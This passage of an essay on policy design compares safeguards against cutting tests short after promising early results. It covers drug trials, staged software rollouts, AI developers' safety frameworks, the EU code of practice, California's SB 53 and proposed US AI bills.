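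AML12 and the two-month rule held, and in both cases people with no product to launch controlled either the decision or the information behind it. However, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though nobody else had to approve its release. Protecting a plan also does not help much if the plan requires too little evidence. The Xigris trial had an independent committee and a strict boundary, but its result still did not hold up.

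### Keeping early results from those who want to launch

People who haven't seen a promising result cannot act on it, which is why some drug trials show interim results only to a monitoring committee. The AML12 trial could continue partly because its doctors did not know that five courses of treatment seemed to be the better option.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows how disclosing interim results can compromise a test. The FDA let the manufacturer, Orexigen, use early results from a large trial as evidence that the drug did not greatly raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes, while the trial continued. When a quarter of the planned events had occurred, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of heart disease. Orexigen made this result public in March 2015. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so the drug group had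 55 events between the two analyses and the placebo group had 43. The apparent reduction in risk had shrunk from 41% to 12%. The trial's leaders ended it that spring because the disclosure had compromised it, leaving its original question unanswered.

The evidence for this design consists mainly of such cases. Even with complete secrecy, a committee can be too easily impressed, and it usually sees only the outcomes that researchers planned to measure.

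AI developers cannot hide results as completely, because the people who build a model use it every day. They could still give the launch decision to someone else, but few have done so in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company's practices may be better than its score suggests.

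Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and was the only company to describe a risk officer in detail. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterward, and must approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

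Under the policy, an outside reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. However, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, after the executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive too late to affect a launch. Anthropic plans to work toward completing the review before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

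### Waiting periods that good results cannot shorten

Unlike secrecy, a minimum period allows everyone to know that the results look good but still requires them to wait. Software companies can build the wait into the system that releases their updates, so nobody has to argue for it each time.

Amazon Web Services' *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020) introduced a description of Amazon's update system by Clare Liguori, one of its engineers. A typical update waits at least one hour after it reaches a small first slice of servers, at least 12 hours after the first geographical region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. Some stages also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. Without that minimum, a wait on a quiet night could end before anyone had used the new code. By the rule of three, 100 requests without a failure make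 a failure rate above about 3% unlikely.

Software monitors each update during the wait and reverses it if an alarm goes off. In an interview quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Liguori said that the reversal usually begins before the engineer on call has logged in. Amazon sends configuration changes through the same kind of pipeline, whereas CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had exempted them. These details about Amazon come from its own account, which does not measure how many outages the waiting prevents.

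Microsoft also releases changes to Azure, its cloud service, in stages. It advises Azure customers to wait hours or days between stages rather than minutes, and to wait longer as an update reaches more people, so that each stage covers different time zones and patterns of use. But on October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration change spread through Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications, and disrupted services for more than eight hours. Automated checks remove the temptation to skip a stage, but a software defect let this change through the checks that should have blocked it.

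Waiting also doesn't help if nobody is measuring the right thing. Another week of testing would have helped with the missing files in Windows only if Microsoft had recognized the reports about them.

#### Time for outside testers in Europe

The European Union has a softer version of this rule for AI. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) should give evaluation teams, including outside ones, adequate time to design, run and analyze their tests. The chapter gives 20 business days as a guide to what is adequate in most cases.

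Four weeks is much longer than the "just days" some testers had for OpenAI's o3, but much shorter than the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. Because the figure is a guide, a company can argue that a particular test needs less time. But it would have to make that argument to a regulator, and an encouraging early result would not obviously justify a shorter test.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes a larger gap in the code. A company does not need outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is one of the criteria for similarity. The similarity exemption saves effort when a company makes a small change to a well-tested model. But it also lets a company rely on a good record instead of a new test, even though the GPT-4o update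 showed that a model can do well on standard evaluations while its behavior gets worse.

### Making changes costly or visible

Some rules let an organization change its plan but penalize the change or make it public. The FDA has offered one such arrangement, the Special Protocol Assessment, since the late 1990s. A drug company sends the agency its plan for a major trial, and the FDA normally responds within 45 days. If they agree, the FDA commits in writing that the trial's design is adequate to support an application for approval. The company can lose that commitment if it later changes the plan without the agency's consent, so it has a strong reason to keep to the plan.

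The agreement binds the FDA too. The main exception is that the agency can withdraw if it discovers a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. In October 2013, it withdrew from its agreement with Amarin, which makes Vascepa, a purified fish oil. Amarin had run the agreed trial and shown that the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. But trials of other drugs had meanwhile suggested that lowering triglycerides might not prevent heart attacks, and the FDA decided that the agreed measure was no longer good enough.

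Amarin then had to wait for the results of a trial of more than 8,000 patients. They were released in 2018, and showed that 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo. The FDA approved the wider use in December 2019. Some researchers think the mineral oil used as a placebo made the benefit look larger than it was. Even so, the case shows why a regulator needs to be able to withdraw from an agreement, and how withdrawing can harm the company and possibly patients.

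#### Public registration

A trial registry makes changes to a trial's plan visible. Researchers record their main outcomes before the trial begins, so anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper. Major medical journals have required registration since 2005.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that, among large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Researchers had begun registering such trials at about that time, which would have made it harder to choose the most favorable outcome after seeing the results. But ordinary care had also improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

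Registration does not work well if nobody compares the registered plan with the published paper. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five undeclared new outcomes.

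The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and half of those took more than three months to appear. Some editors objected that registry entries can be out of date and that the team had misjudged legitimate changes. Those objections may be right for some trials, but readers have only the public record to check, which is a reason to keep it accurate.

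#### Changes to AI safety frameworks

California applied a similar idea to AI in Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The EU's code requires companies to record in a changelog how and why a framework changed, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

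California's deadline allows a company to loosen a requirement, release a model under the looser version the next week, and explain the change two weeks after that. The penalties are also modest for such large companies. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

So far, little evidence suggests that having to give reasons has made companies more open about what they changed. Zhu found that developers failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in those made after. The comparison covered only three earlier revisions and five later ones, too few to rule out an effect.

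Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong document, because a company can truthfully explain why it made its safeguards "less prescriptive" without listing the safeguards it dropped. Zhu proposes that developers instead list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave out fewer changes, while the length of their explanations made less difference. This pattern is weak because it comes from only eight revisions.

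When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries failed to fully identify two of them. But a marked-up copy also shows every trivial edit, without distinguishing the important ones. A developer could meet a duty to list changes and still bury the important ones among hundreds of others.

Readers also need old versions to check what changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file's text but kept the same web address or version number. Two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. Anthropic keeps a detailed changelog for its separate legal compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

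### Early permission in return for later evidence

Accelerated approval, the route Makena took, lets people act on an early result before the confirmatory trial is finished. But once a company can sell the drug, it has less reason to finish that trial quickly. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, it gave the manufacturer, Biogen, until 2030 to report the confirmatory trial's results.

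In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The company must now report the trial's progress every six months. Congress also made it a violation of federal law to fail to carry out the trial with due diligence, and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval addresses the problem seen with Makena, where patients had little reason to accept a placebo once they could get the drug. FDA cancer specialists reported in 2022 that, among drugs that later lost their approval, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if a confirmatory trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because companies that start early may also be better organized in other ways.

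The FDA has used both of its new powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, and the company said the only obstacle was slow enrollment in its confirmatory trials. In February 2024 the FDA had used the faster procedure for the first time, to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. That took about seven months from the formal notice, while Makena's withdrawal took about two and a half years from the FDA drug center's proposal. The comparison somewhat overstates the new procedure's speed, because Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

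It is too early to know whether the reform has produced better evidence, since a confirmatory trial can take many years. Even if the FDA enforces the deadlines for these trials, it can still accept easier measures of benefit than survival or quality of life. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval, but only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or have a better quality of life.

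For AI, early permission usually means limited access, as when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. A company can withdraw a model from its own service within a day or so, which is much easier than recalling a drug, but it cannot take back a model once it has published the weights. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a company following the EU's code must submit a safety report before it releases a model and update the report as risks evolve. This resembles a duty to keep producing evidence, but permission does not expire if the company fails to produce it.

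### Rules that make early looks legitimate

People will often look at results early regardless of the plan, so some statisticians prefer to make looking harmless. In an *adaptive design*, researchers write down in advance how they may change a trial in response to the results. STAMPEDE, the British prostate cancer trial, tested several treatments at once and dropped those that fell short at planned looks. In 2011 it stopped giving new patients celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and continued testing the other treatments.

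Such a rule can still lead to a bad decision if its assumptions are wrong. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of Aduhelm after a planned analysis predicted that both would fail. The method assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both. Biogen had already stopped giving patients the drug when it added the data collected after the analysis's cutoff. With those data, one trial looked positive and the other did not. The dispute over the results lasted until Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

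A stopping boundary usually requires researchers to say roughly how many times they will look at the data, or at least how large the full trial will be. *Anytime-valid* methods remove this requirement. Researchers can look after every new result, stop whenever they like, or continue past the planned end, and the false positive rate still stays below the chosen limit.

The simplest version works like a bet. Suppose that researchers compare two treatments in matched pairs and start with a score of 1. They multiply the score by 1.5 each time the new treatment does better, and by 0.5 each time the old one does. If the treatments are equally good, each outcome has a probability of one half, so the average multiplier is

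0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

and the score is like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler could do it more often, the average winnings would exceed $1, and the game would not be fair. The researchers can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the score reaches 20, and the chance of a false positive is at most 5% however many times they look.

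In the earlier example of 12 pairs, the new treatment did better in nine. The score would be 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or about 4.8, so the researchers would need to continue. If the new treatment had done better in each of the first eight pairs, the score would have reached 25.6 and they could have stopped there.

The drawback is that the test's length is unpredictable. If the new treatment does better in 75% of pairs, the score reaches 20 after about 24 pairs on average, though it sometimes takes far longer. An ordinary test with exactly 23 pairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting the same difference. The multipliers in the example suit a difference of that size, and the score would grow more slowly if the true difference were smaller.

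Optimizely adopted a method of this kind in January 2015, less than a year after its customers started the experiments that Berman and colleagues studied. Customers could then check their dashboards every day without raising the false positive rate. But a test stopped early under this method can still exaggerate an effect or miss harms that take time to appear.

### When a rule does more harm than good

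Each of these designs can delay something useful. Patients may have waited six years for Vascepa's wider approval, and people died of Covid-19 while the FDA waited for safety data. A rule can also keep a poor test in use. Anthropic gave up fixed tests because they went out of date, and under a strict rule it would have had to keep using tests that its models easily passed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this as a dilemma for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

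This objection is strong against rules with no exceptions, but an organization can write exceptions in advance, stating who may shorten a test, on what grounds, and what evidence it must still provide afterward. Similarly, the PROWESS-SHOCK protocol provided for higher enrollment if fewer patients died than expected. A company could also decide beforehand how to replace an outdated test. For example, it might run the old and new tests together on one model, and set the new threshold before anyone sees the next model's results. That would have let Anthropic improve its tests without leaving outsiders to wonder whether a result had influenced the change.

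No one can foresee every good reason for an exception to the plan. When an unforeseen reason comes up, it helps to judge it separately from the results. For example, discovering that the test measures the wrong thing is a reason to change it whether the results look good or bad. An objection that people would raise only when the test stood in their way is probably a poor reason.

#### Security patches

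Emergencies are the hardest case for a waiting period, because attackers may already be using the flaw that an update repairs. Suppose a company has a million computers and attackers are breaking into 500 every hour. A patch would stop this, but it has a 1% chance of containing a fault that crashes every computer that receives it.

| Release plan | Expected crashes | Expected extra break-ins | Total |
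|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 computers first, then everyone after an hour | 100 | About 500 | About 600 |
| 10,000 computers first, then everyone after a day | 100 | About 12,000 | About 12,100 |

These invented figures are based on the assumptions that a fault appears within an hour and that a crash is as bad as a break-in. Under those assumptions, waiting a day is worse than not waiting, but waiting an hour is far better than either. In an emergency, it is therefore usually better to shorten a stage than to skip it.

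Amazon applies this logic to urgent changes. According to Liguori, a team can shorten the waiting time for a security fix, but this requires a review by some of the company's most senior engineers. The update still passes through every stage, and the team limits it to the smallest change that will solve the problem. Liguori described such cases as extremely rare, which matters because frequent exceptions would make the shorter wait routine.

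Returning to an earlier version requires a shorter wait than moving to a new one, because people have already tested the old version in real use. OpenAI was right to restore the previous GPT-4o without weeks of evaluation.

### What AI developers do and what the law requires

AI developers have adopted parts of several designs, mostly in a form that leaves the final decision with the company.

| Design | What developers do | Rules in force | What the bills in Congress would add |
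|---|---|---|---|
| Separating results from the launch decision | Anthropic has outside reviewers, but its executives decide | The EU's code calls for outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Testing by government evaluators or independent organizations |
| Minimum periods | OpenAI's published terms for outside testers set none | The EU's code gives 20 business days as a guide | No minimum testing period in published summaries |
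| Costly or visible changes | Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions | California requires a justification, and the EU's code a changelog | Safety standards that companies could not rewrite, under one bill |
| Early permission, later evidence | Some models start with limited access | The EU's code requires updated safety reports | Power to block dangerous models |
| Rules for early looks | Not part of Anthropic's policy | None | None in published summaries |

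AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

Congress has three main proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

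The FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most discretion. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which would have required independent audits and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It has no binding federal safety standards, so it would give outsiders more information about a company's tests without setting the result a model must achieve.

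Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would check their evidence. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Under the act, a company with an encouraging early result could not decide by itself that it had seen enough evidence.

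The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before public release. This would have covered the weeks when Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview and outsiders knew little about it. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also require a company to state limits on how fast its models' capabilities will grow and keep to them, which would make a voluntary plan enforceable.

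Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the act would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not do so for 18 months, about as long as Anthropic took to go from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2.

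Giving the decision to a government would not remove the pressure to cut a test short, as the White House's resistance to the two-month vaccine rule showed. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model but could also choose not to.
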